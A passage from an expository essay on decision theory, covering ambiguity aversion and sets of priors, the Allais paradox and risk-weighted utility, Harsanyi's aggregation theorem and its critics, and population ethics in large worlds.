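- If both coins land heads, you win for certain, and if both land tails, you lose.
- If only the first lands heads, you win when the ball is black, which has a probability between 0 and 2/3.
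- If only the second lands heads, you win when the ball isn't black, which has a probability between 1/3 and 1.

Each case has probability 1/4, so the lower bound is ¼ + 0 + ¼ × ⅓ = 1/3, and a similar sum gives an upper bound of 2/3. The value returns to 1/2 only if the two bounds have equal weights. This argument works against unequal weights on these bounds, but it does not apply to an agent who uses the maxmin rule with a set of priors, provided the coins are independent of the ball. She evaluates the bet separately for each possible urn, and her probability of winning is 1/2 for every urn.

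Equal weights have an odd consequence. If the twenty balls may be black, white or green, then "black" and "black or white" both have bounds of 0 and 2/3, so the agent values both tickets at 1/3, although the second wins whenever the first does and perhaps more often. But her value for black doesn't depend on how many colours she lists, which has some appeal when nobody can say how many kinds of thing there are. A common alternative, the principle of insufficient reason, gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. It gives black a probability of 1/3 if the list for the twenty balls contains two colours and 2/9 if it contains three.

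### How averse are people to ambiguity?

Earlier experimenters commonly classed 60 to 70 per cent of choices as ambiguity-averse. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, expected to find a similar share and wanted to know whether Hurwicz's rule explained it. They varied the proportion of red to find two probabilities of red for each subject: r₁, at which she was indifferent between red and black, and r₂, at which she was indifferent between "black or white" and "red or white".

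A subject who obeys the sure-thing principle has r₁ = r₂, and one who also treats black and white as equally likely has r₁ = r₂ = 1/3. An ambiguity-averse subject has r₁ below r₂. The extreme case is a maxmin agent who allows for every possible urn, with r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1/2. Three successive choices placed each number in one of eight intervals between 0 and 1/2.

Binmore and colleagues used decks of cards instead of an urn and tried to show subjects that nobody was cheating. Subjects watched the experimenter count out a practice deck and put it through a shuffling machine, and then one subject turned over the third card. At the end, the experimenters played two of each subject's 24 choices for real money, and the Harvard subjects left with 22 dollars on average. A second version, with 76 subjects in London, described the same tickets differently, for instance as "black and white" instead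 of "not red". A third version removed the pairs of choices that made Raiffa's way of cancelling the ambiguity easy.

About a third of the observations fell in the region around r₁ = r₂ = 1/3, compared with the one in sixteen expected from random answers. The maxmin rule did very badly, and so did Hurwicz's rule with h well below 1/2. The researchers also fitted a model in which each subject has a single underlying value for r₁ and r₂ but sometimes strays from it. The average value was 0.312, and in the best fit subjects followed their underlying values with probability 0.90 when that meant an ambiguity-averse answer and 0.80 when it meant an ambiguity-loving one. A version with no ambiguity aversion, with both probabilities at 0.82, was rejected at the 10 per cent level but not at the 5 per cent level.

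The stricter criterion explains part of the difference from earlier work. On the choice between red and black alone, 53, 68 and 73 per cent of observations in the three versions would have counted as strongly ambiguity-averse. Many subjects avoided the ambiguous ticket in one kind of choice but not in the other. Results also differed between the first two versions, although the questions were logically identical. The wording may not be the cause, because the subjects also differed in age and nationality.

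Trust probably also matters. Someone who suspects that the experimenter has stacked the deck is playing against an opponent, so preparing for the worst is reasonable. Binmore and colleagues designed their procedure to limit such suspicion and so keep the subjects' world small. Their results are therefore good evidence that people in a transparent small world come close to treating unknown colours as equally likely. They don't show how the same people would or should act when they can't rule out tricks and surprises.

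### Changing plans on the way

Ellsberg's preferences violate the sure-thing principle, and someone who has them can pay money and get nothing in return. Suppose the prize is 30 dollars, utility is proportional to money, and a maxmin agent holds the "red or white" ticket. She values it at 10 dollars and the "black or white" ticket at 20, so she pays 5 dollars to swap.

Someone then looks at the ball and tells her whether it is white. If it is, she wins 30 dollars, but her old ticket would have won the same, so she has wasted the 5 dollars she paid to swap. If it isn't, her new ticket wins only if the ball is black, and her old one would win only if it is red. Updating each prior by Bayes' rule, she finds that black now has a probability between 0 and 2/3 and red has one between 1/3 and 1. Her new ticket is now worth nothing to her and the old one is worth 10 dollars, so she pays another 5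 to swap back, which means that she would have been better off never swapping, whatever the ball's colour.

The usual reply is that a sensible agent looks ahead, sees that she would swap back, and so keeps her first ticket and loses nothing. But that ticket is worth only 10 dollars to her, and without the announcement she could have had one worth 20 for a fee of 5. She would therefore pay up to 5 dollars not to be told about the ball, although the information is free. An expected-utility maximiser with a single prior never pays to avoid free information of this kind.

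She could also make a plan and stick to it. "Black or white" was attractive because any shortage of black balls meant more white ones, and the announcement "not white" removes half of that hedge. A defender can say that the hedge was worth having when she chose it, and that she should keep to the plan even though her ranking of the tickets has since reversed. This is coherent, but it requires her to act against her present preferences.

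Some theorists instead enlarge the set of priors until updating can no longer reverse a plan. Here, the agent would have to let the chance of white vary independently of the chance of red if the ball isn't white. The enlarged set contains priors that give red a probability as low as 1/9, although she knows the probability is 1/3. Under the maxmin rule, she then prefers "red or white" from the start, which makes her consistent but removes the preference that the rule was meant to explain.

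Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Adam Elga argues that single priors satisfy a principle about sequences of choices that no promising rule for sets of priors satisfies. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga did not prove his case. *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* goes further than Elga, concluding that every rule proposed until then was incoherent, and then offers a more modest rule. Looking ahead prevents the sure loss in the urn example, but it requires the agent to know in advance what she might learn, which she often can't in a large world.

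### The Allais choices

The other group of refinements began with choices in which all the probabilities are known. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known of these choices in 1953. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed presents them as bets on a number drawn at random from 1 to 100.

| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
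| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B because they would rather have a guaranteed million than risk getting nothing. Most also prefer C to D, since they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. Yet A and B differ only on the first eleven numbers, where A is identical to D and B is identical to C. According to the sure-thing principle, the last column should make no difference to either choice.

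No utility function fits the common pattern. Since the end points are arbitrary, let nothing have utility 0 and a million have utility 1, and let v be the utility of five million. A has a higher expected utility than B only if

1 > 0.89 + 0.10v,

which requires v to be below 1.1. C has a higher expected utility than D only if 0.10v > 0.11, which requires v to be above 1.1.

Savage gave the common answers to these choices at first, then decided he had made a mistake and changed them. A defender of expected utility can also describe the outcomes more fully, as Savage did with the bathing suit. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel worse than getting nothing from a long shot. If v is 1.3, A beats B only if the more painful nothing has a utility below −2, so the regret must be more than twice as large as the gain from a million. Some people may feel that much regret, but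 others seem to care about the risk itself.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

To let risk matter, a theorist might replace each probability p with a weight such as p². If this is done to each outcome separately, the agent can prefer a sure amount to a gamble that always pays more. A certain 100 dollars gets a weight of 1, but an even chance of 101 or 102 dollars gets two weights of 1/4, so the agent prefers the 100 dollars. Quiggin, in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, recalls that the original version of prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk, ran into difficulties by applying one weighting function to all events. In 1982 he had proposed a solution, now called rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the gamble's outcomes.

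The idea is easier to see if we rewrite expected utility. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on. The agent is sure of at least u₁. She gets the improvement from u₁ to u₂ with the probability of doing at least as well as u₂, and so on up the list:

EU = u₁ + P(at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + P(at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

This gives the same total as the ordinary formula. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory applies a function r to each of these probabilities before multiplying. If r(p) is less than p, the agent weights improvements by less than their probabilities, and the worst outcome counts for more. Quiggin's theory is mostly used to describe people's behaviour, while Buchak defends hers as an account of rational choice. In her account, r represents an attitude to risk that is separate from belief and desire.

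Buchak's standard example is r(p) = p². If the three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the calculation is as follows.

| Gamble | Calculation | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.10² × 2 | 0.0200 |
| D | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |

The agent prefers A to B and C to D, as most people do, and would do so if five million had any utility between 1.21 and 2.99, not just 2. But r(p) = p² represents a strong dislike of risk. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that someone with this function who valued money in proportion to its amount would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 299.

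### When every prize is a gamble

Thoma and Weisberg's more serious objection concerns Savage's small worlds. In Savage's grand world, winning a guaranteed million, like winning a car, is really a gamble over how the rest of the winner's life will go. An expected-utility maximiser can ignore this by giving the million the average utility of the lives it might lead to, because her calculation gives the same answer whether or not she treats those lives as one outcome.

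Risk-weighting doesn't have this property. With r(p) = p², a gamble with equal chances of utility 0, 1 and 2 has a value of (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If we combine the two lower outcomes into one and give it the risk-weighted value of an even chance of 0 and 1, which is 1/4, the value of the whole gamble falls to 4/9. Buchak accepts that the agent must therefore apply the theory to the fully described outcomes of the grand world.

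To test the Allais choices there, Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives. The curves for nothing, one million and five million are centred at 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The spread is so small that an ordinary life has less than a one in three million chance of turning out as well as the average life with a million. The risk-weighted values are now 0.887 for A and 0.900 for B, and −0.073 for C and −0.079 for D. The agent therefore prefers B to A and C to D, as she would if she maximised expected utility.

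Background risk reverses the ranking because it lowers A's value more than B's. With r(p) = p², a gamble's risk-weighted value equals the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. In A, both draws come from the same curve, and the worse one falls 0.113 below the centre on average. In B, the two draws come from different curves about one time in five, and those curves are so far apart that background risk hardly affects which draw is worse. Background risk therefore lowers A's value by 0.113 but B's by only about 0.090. That difference exceeds A's original lead of 0.0099, so B overtakes A.

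Thoma and Weisberg looked for other settings that would restore the common pattern. They tried functions of the form r(p) = pˣ with x from 1 to 10. At a standard deviation of 0.2 none worked, because as x rose the agent came to prefer D to C before she preferred A to B. At 0.19, x had to lie between 2.5 and 2.6, and at 0.1, between 2.05 and nearly 2.9. They argue that a preference as common as Allais's shouldn't depend on such precise settings, or on near-certainty that a million will improve one's life. They allow that other risk functions or more realistic models of a life might do better. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) adapts the theory's way of assigning weights.

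### Buchak's replies

In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak agrees that the theory applies only to the grand world but disputes the model. She thinks a utility of 2 for five million is too high for most people. If utility follows the logarithm of wealth, five million is worth less than twice as much as one million to anyone who starts with less than about 340,000 dollars. She also argues that the curves should be lopsided. A million makes the worst lives much less likely, so its curve should have a high peak and a long tail towards bad outcomes, while the curve for an ordinary life should have a long tail towards good ones.

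With a utility of 1.3 for five million, strongly skewed curves and r(p) = p², the common pattern returns at a spread of up to 0.17. Skewing a bell curve also narrows it, so the standard deviation is only about 0.106. The chance that a life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it is again about one in three million. Thoma and Weisberg granted roughly this level of confidence in their own model and called it implausible. The reply shows that the pattern can survive, but it still requires far more confidence that money will improve a life than most people's lives would justify.

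Buchak's other reply is more persuasive, though it requires her to concede more. People who hear a thought experiment usually accept its terms, and those who answer Allais's questions seem to treat the million as a fixed good. In that idealised problem, their reasoning about A's guaranteed minimum is correct, and risk-weighting captures it. If they really face gambles over whole lives, they are misapplying that reasoning, and it is no flaw in the theory that it doesn't endorse the result.

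She cites some evidence about how people reason. In a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, about 40 per cent of subjects made the Allais choices, but 80 per cent in one experiment and 50 per cent in another judged the written argument for those choices more logical than the argument against them. In 2003, Adam Oliver found the same pattern in 14 of 38 people choosing between health outcomes. Only seven of those 14 explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit rank weighting, two seemed to be shifting their view of what counted as a loss, and three combined both kinds of reasoning. So concern for the worst outcomes influences some people, but these numbers are too small to show how many.

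Even if Buchak is right about the thought experiment, the advice for real life changes very little. Thoma and Weisberg note that, by Buchak's own account and under plausible assumptions, people who maximise risk-weighted utility and people who maximise expected utility make almost the same choices in the grand world. An agent who needs a shortcut would do better to maximise expected utility in a small world, because lumping outcomes together distorts the risk-weighted calculation but not the expected-utility one. If the agent insists that she is free to decide where her outcomes end, the same million would count as a final outcome in one decision and as a gamble in another, as when she compares interest rates, and her attitude to it could change with the framing.

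### The states still have to be on the list

Having many priors doesn't prepare an agent for a state she hasn't listed. If she considers only urns with red, black and white balls, all her priors give green a probability of zero. She can add a catch-all state, but the rules in this section don't supply its utility. In the medicine example from the discussion of unforeseen outcomes, the old medicine is worth 0.70 + 0.01v and the new one 0.75 + 0.10v, where v is the utility of an unforeseen effect. A maxmin agent uses the lowest v she allows, but she has to choose that limit herself. If it is −1, she prefers the old medicine, by 0.69 to 0.65. If it is −0.5, she prefers the new one, by 0.70 to 0.695.

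Rank weighting needs even more information, because the agent must rank the unforeseen effect among the other outcomes before she can weight it. With r(p) = p² and an effect no better than failure, the new medicine is the better choice only if v is above about −0.43, compared with −0.56 for expected utility. The agent is more cautious, but she still has to find v. "Risk and Rationality", a review of Buchak's book of the same name, notes that her theorem inherits several weaknesses from Savage's framework, including the difficulty of reducing a grand-world problem to a manageable small one.

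Binmore's extension goes furthest towards a method for large worlds. The Martian can bet on odd and even without new probabilities, but she has to hear someone bet on them first. She doesn't know that the wheel has 36 numbers that matter to the players, and she can't put bounds on a bet on 17 until somebody makes one.

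## Does expected-utility theory imply that a group should maximise the sum of its members' utilities?

A government, a family or a board of trustees also has to choose under uncertainty, on behalf of people who want different things. These people's utility scales have no common unit, but the economist John Harsanyi argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that expected-utility theory still gives the group a total to maximise, provided that the group respects its members' unanimous preferences. He took the group's preferences to be the moral judgements of someone who considers everyone's interests impartially.

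### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three assumptions.

- Each of n people has preferences over the same lotteries, and these satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Call their utility functions u₁ to uₙ.
- The group's preferences over those lotteries also satisfy the axioms. Call its utility function u₀.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is the Pareto principle for indifference.

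It follows that there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery,

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The constant b does not affect any choice. If the group must also rank one lottery above another whenever some member prefers the first and no member prefers the second, all the weights are positive.

The proof is short when there are two people and each can gain without affecting the other. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a kidney. Ann, Ben and the group each have utility 0 if nobody gets one. Ann has utility 1 if only she gets one, and Ben has utility 1 if only he does. Let a₁ be the group's utility when only Ann gets a kidney, and a₂ its utility when only Ben does.

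Any other outcome, such as a drug that gives Ann utility 0.3 and Ben 0.5, can be compared with a lottery over the only kidney. For this drug, the lottery gives Ann the kidney with probability 0.3, Ben with probability 0.5, and nobody with probability 0.2. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between the drug and the lottery, so the group must be indifferent too. Since the group maximises expected utility, the lottery is worth 0.3a₁ + 0.5a₂ to it, and the drug must be worth the same.

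No such lottery exists for a better drug that gives them 0.9 each, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. But a one-in-ten chance of the better drug, with no treatment otherwise, gives them 0.09 each. By the same argument, that chance is worth 0.09a₁ + 0.09a₂ to the group, so the drug itself is worth ten times as much, or 0.9a₁ + 0.9a₂. Similar mixtures extend the argument to outcomes that are worse than no treatment.

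The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so someone still has to decide how Ann's units compare with Ben's. Mongin (1994) explains that Harsanyi had two other arguments for utilitarianism. One was that comparisons between people have a factual basis. The other was based on an impartial observer behind a "veil of ignorance", who doesn't know which member of society she will be. The theorem also takes the list of people as given, so it doesn't settle what to do when the population is vast or infinite.

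### A coin between two claimants

Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to a single kidney, and the group gives them equal weight. The group could give the kidney to Ann or toss a coin for it. For comparison, imagine a third policy that cures both if the coin lands heads and neither if it lands tails.

| Policy | Heads (Ann, Ben) | Tails (Ann, Ben) | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum |
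|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss for it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Harsanyi's sum ranks all three policies equally. Diamond (1967) objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, that tossing a coin for the kidney is better than giving it to Ann because the toss gives Ben a fair chance. This preference violates the sure-thing principle, because the two policies differ only if the coin lands tails. In that case Ben gets the kidney under the coin toss and Ann gets it under the other policy, and the group regards those outcomes as equally good.

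Harsanyi thought that groups should follow the principle too. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called it an absolutely compelling requirement for serious policy decisions, and he said the same of the assumption that only the probabilities of outcomes matter, not the process that produces them. Someone who agrees can still recommend tossing a coin to guard against favouritism, but a perfectly impartial doctor would not need to toss one.

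Diamond's supporters can try describing the outcomes more fully, as Savage did with the bathing suit. Ben may be less aggrieved by losing a fair toss than by being passed over, so that losing the toss has utility 0.1 for him instead of 0. If the same is true of Ann, tossing for the kidney yields a sum of 1.1 and Harsanyi's rule recommends it. But this works only if the claimants care about fairness. If Ann doesn't mind whether she gets the kidney by a toss or by decree, and Ben doesn't mind how he loses it, Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. So the dispute is partly about whether one procedure can be better than another without being better for anyone.

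Diamond's preference also causes a problem after the toss. Suppose Ann wins. The group can now give her the kidney or toss again, and if tossing was better than giving it to her before, it is hard to see why it isn't better now. The group could reasonably answer that Ben has had his chance, but then its ranking of the remaining options depends on options it no longer has.

A different concern, for equal outcomes, conflicts directly with the Pareto principle. Someone with this concern may prefer "both or neither" to tossing a coin for the kidney, because the toss always leaves one person cured and the other not. But Ann and Ben are each indifferent between the two policies, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too.

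### Does the sum measure welfare?

Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, and Harsanyi took his theorem to support them. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem represent preferences among lotteries and need not measure welfare. John Weymark later developed this objection. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls it "the standard objection".

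Suppose we can measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ann and Ben are both cautious about risks to their own welfare, each with a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. One policy gives them 49 units of welfare each. Another gives Ann 100 and Ben nothing. Total welfare is higher under the unequal policy, by 100 to 98, but the sum of utilities is higher under the equal one, by 14 to 10. A group that follows Harsanyi with equal weights therefore chooses the equal policy, while a utilitarian who maximises total welfare chooses the unequal one.

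Even the addition is partly a matter of notation. If we raise e to the power of each person's expected utility and multiply the results, we rank policies exactly as we would by adding the expected utilities, so the group's preferences don't show that adding is more fundamental than multiplying. Getting from the theorem to utilitarianism requires a separate argument that these utilities are amounts of welfare.

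Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) argue that Harsanyi's theorem is relevant to utilitarianism after all. They start with a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, and assume that her ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then implies that she evaluates outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a utility equal to the square root of their welfare, and they face a choice between 49 units of welfare each for certain and a coin toss that gives both of them 100 or both of them nothing. Each prefers the certain 49, which has utility 7, to the toss, which has expected utility 5. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare prefers the toss, by 100 to 98, and so violates the Pareto principle. Switching to another expected-utility ranking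 would not help her, because to satisfy Pareto it would still have to add up weighted square roots of welfare. She can satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions only if people are neutral towards risks to their own welfare, or if their attitudes to risk define the welfare scale, and many people would reject both claims.

In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) proposes changing the Pareto principle. He calls the usual version an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what people prefer with what is good overall. His version links what is good for each person with what is good overall, so a smoker's preference for another cigarette would not count as evidence that smoking is good for him. The theorem then applies directly to people's good, but only if comparisons of good obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Someone must still show that the resulting numbers measure amounts of good.

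### When beliefs differ

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities, so everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. In many group decisions, people also disagree about the probabilities. Suppose that Ann and Ben can take a dispute to court or drop it, and that their utilities are on a common scale. Dropping it gives each of them 0. If they go to court, Ann wins in state s and Ben wins otherwise. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 20, since a trial is costly and exhausting. Each of them is 90 per cent sure of winning.

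| | Ann wins (state s) | Ben wins | Own probability of winning | Own expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −20 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 |
| Ben | −20 | +10 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | | |

Both prefer going to court, but the total is −10 whoever wins. A group that maximises the expected total will therefore drop the case, against both members' preferences, whatever probability it assigns to s. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people could each gain from a binding agreement, whereas here an agreement to go to court causes the loss.

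The group could satisfy the Pareto principle in this one case by using unequal weights. If it gives Ann's utility a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2, and adopts Ann's probability of 0.9, then going to court is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 14 = 2.2. But the group would have to use the same weights and probability for every other plan, and they can't satisfy the principle for all of them.

To see why, suppose the group respects Pareto and has a single probability q for s and a single utility function. Harsanyi's argument still applies to whole plans, so the group's value for any plan is a₁ times Ann's expected utility plus a₂ times Ben's. Consider a ticket that gives Ann 1 unit of utility if s occurs and never affects Ben. Ann values it at 0.9, so the group must value it at 0.9a₁. But using its own probability, the group values the ticket at qa₁, so q must be 0.9 unless a₁ is zero. A similar ticket for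 Ben shows that q must be 0.1 unless a₂ is zero. The group can't hold both probabilities, so it has to ignore either Ann or Ben.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved a general result of this kind. They considered procedures that form the group's probabilities from its members' probabilities alone, and its utilities from their utilities alone. If such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and always selects a Pareto-optimal plan, the group's beliefs must be those of one member, called a dictator.

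*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1993, published as an article in 1995) proves a similar result for one fixed group whose members and observer all satisfy Savage's postulates, so the result does not depend on asking a single procedure to deal with every possible group. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* sets out the two-person case, where the conclusions are sharpest. Suppose that the two people's probabilities differ and that neither person's utilities are just a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's.

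- If the group must prefer whatever both members strictly prefer, it has to adopt one member's probabilities and utilities entirely.
- If it must also side with one member whenever the other is indifferent, no solution exists. Even dictatorship fails, because the group would ignore the other member when the dictator didn't care.

The conflict disappears if the members have the same probabilities or, with suitable weights, the same utilities. In larger groups it can also disappear when some members' probabilities or utilities are combinations of other members'. A real committee is unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

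Mongin also examined a way to avoid the contradiction while keeping the Pareto principle. If the group may drop Savage's requirement that an outcome have the same value in every state, it can add up its members' expected utilities. In the court case, it then values going to court at 7 + 7 = 14. But such a group has no probability for s, since it weights Ann's gain in that state by 0.9 and Ben's loss there by 0.1. Mongin thought this gave up too much of the Bayesian theory, and requiring the group to have definite probabilities brings back versions of the impossibility.

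The group also chooses a plan whose total is worse in every state. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, describe this as a conflict between Pareto dominance, which favours the plan that everyone prefers, and statewise dominance, which favours the plan that is better in every state. Mongin and Pivato (2018) connect this conflict to timing. A group can respect people's preferences both before and after uncertainty resolves if the probabilities are known, but in general it can't if people assign their own probabilities.

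### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Most theorists who accept the impossibility results would rather weaken the Pareto principle than give up the group's consistency. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) gives an independent reason to weaken the principle. He calls unanimity spurious when people share preferences but hold them for different reasons.

His main example is a proposed bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want their way of life to disappear and believe the bridge will end it. The rest want to preserve it and believe the bridge will bring a little convenience without changing much. Everyone wants the bridge. Mongin argues that an outside organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build it, because a bare preference isn't a reason, and the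 reasons behind the preferences conflict. He concludes only that their agreement can't settle whether to build the bridge, not that the bridge is a bad idea.

He extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants it for the first effect despite the second, and another wants it for the second despite the first. The argument is weaker here. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that people commonly accept trade between those with different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong. When beliefs are incompatible, at least one must be wrong. Both groups get what they expected when the bridge's effects are known, whereas in the court case either Ann or Ben will be surprised by the outcome.

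Because of this difference between tastes and beliefs, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) propose a narrower principle in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. In their example, two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each has utility 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Their restricted Pareto condition applies only to plans whose outcomes have probabilities that all members agree on. If every member is indifferent between two such plans, the group must be indifferent too.

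The condition holds if and only if the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to 1. It is a rule about agreed probabilities, but it also determines how to combine conflicting ones. The proof starts with an event to which every member gives probability ½. Each member is then indifferent between getting x if the event occurs and y otherwise, and the reverse. The group must be indifferent too, so if it prefers x to y, it must also give the event probability ½. The rest of the proof uses Savage's finely divisible states to extend this agreement to a linear rule for all events.

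With equal weights, the group in the court case averages the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, assigns s a probability of ½, and drops the case. Without further conditions, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights are equal or even positive, and it permits a dictator.

The obvious drawback is that the group may now overrule all its members at once, which Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) call puzzling. Gilboa and his co-authors claim only that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that society should forbid it. One could still let Ann and Ben go to court on the separate ground that adults may run their own affairs.

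A harder problem is that agreement about probabilities can also be misleading. Mongin gives an example with an urn, and the numbers here are added for illustration. Nine in ten of the balls are black and the rest are white. Ann and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Both answer 0.1. Anyone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 0.9, so the observer can infer that both drew white and that the number was certainly even. The restricted condition still requires the group to answer 0.1, like its members.

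*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this kind of objection and adds that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition would already know enough to pool their information. In the urn example, Ann gives probability zero to every state in which she drew black, and Ben does the same for his own draw, so the only state left is the one in which both drew white. If they told each other their answers, they would work this out themselves. Conversation may not help in the court case, because Savage's postulates allow people with different priors to keep disagreeing after sharing all their evidence.

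Averaging probabilities also conflicts with Bayes' rule. Suppose Ann and Ben find a document that is three times as likely to turn up if Ann is going to win as if Ben is. By Bayes' rule, Ann's probability for s rises from 0.9 to about 0.96 and Ben's from 0.1 to 0.25, so their average becomes about 0.61. But a group that started at their original average of ½ and updated on the same document should reach 0.75. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that, given continuity and a minimal Pareto requirement, a group can both maximise expected utility and follow Bayes' rule only if it combines utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically. With equal weights, this means multiplying the two probabilities of each state, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The group then reaches 0.75 whether it combines the probabilities before or after updating. In the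 urn example, the geometric rule gets the right answer because it eliminates every state that either person has ruled out. But it violates the restricted Pareto condition, since both members assigned a probability of 0.1 and the group assigns a different one.

The no-betting condition of 2013 endorses a unanimous preference only if some single set of probabilities would justify it for everyone. Going to court fails this test, because Ann would need a probability for s above 2/3 and Ben one below 1/3. Many ordinary contracts pass. A farmer who thinks hail has a 10 per cent chance of ruining her crop may buy insurance from a company that puts the chance at 8 per cent, and both might still want the contract if they agreed on 9 per cent. The restricted condition of 2004 doesn't apply to this contract, because the parties disagree about the probability of hail damage. But the no-betting condition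 is incomplete too, because it gives no guidance on plans that fail it.

Replacing each person's single prior with a set of priors doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who may leave some options unranked, and finds that a dual form of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting their tastes even when everyone has the same set of priors.

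Another school of welfare economists applies the Pareto principle only to final outcomes and lets the group use its own probabilities to choose among plans. These economists don't say where the probabilities should come from. Critics, including Broome, add that these outcomes are gambles too, like the car in Savage's small world. If Ann and Ben also disagree about whether the loser will appeal, the preferences between outcomes that the group respects may again rest on incompatible beliefs.

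## Does adding up welfare still guide choice when populations are vast or infinite?

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed list of people, but many choices also affect how many people will live. A government that prevents a nuclear war may make billions of later lives possible, and it needs some way to weigh those lives against the welfare of people alive now. On an additive view, each individual contributes value independently of the others, and the value of the world is the sum. The simplest such view is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. Average utilitarianism, which values a world by its average welfare, isn't additive, because the effect of one life on the average depends on everyone else's welfare.

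Tarsney and Thomas (2020) use an example in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* to show how far the total and average views can diverge. Ten billion people each have welfare 1. You can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create n new people with welfare 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better once n is above about 6.7 billion, because it then adds more than the 10 billion units of welfare gained by raising everyone. On the average view it is never better, because it brings the average to less than 1.5, while raising everyone brings it to 2. Many arguments for protecting humanity's long-term future rely on the number of people who might live in it, so they seem to need an additive view.

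### Averages in a crowded universe

The example leaves out people whom the choice doesn't affect, such as past generations or the inhabitants of distant planets. Suppose another 10¹² people exist either way, each with welfare 1.

| Option | Welfare added above level 1 | Total population | Rise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise ten billion people to 2 | 10¹⁰ | 1.01 × 10¹² | 0.0099 |
| Create n people at 1.5 | 0.5n | 1.01 × 10¹² + n | 0.5n/(1.01 × 10¹² + n) |

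Creating people now raises the average more once n exceeds about 2.04 × 10¹⁰.

The general result follows from measuring everyone's welfare from the background average. Let z be the size of the background population and c its average welfare. For each option, let x be the number of people outside the background, and let S be the sum of their welfare levels after subtracting c from each. The background contributes nothing to S, so the average welfare of the whole world is

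c + S/(x + z).

As z grows, the denominators for any two options become almost equal, so the ranking comes to depend on S alone. Ranking worlds by S is an additive view called critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a critical level, here c. In the example, S is 10¹⁰ for raising everyone and 0.5n for creating people, so in the limit creation is better when n exceeds 2 × 10¹⁰. The background needn't be enormous. If n is 30 billion, creation is better on the average view once the background exceeds 50 billion people.

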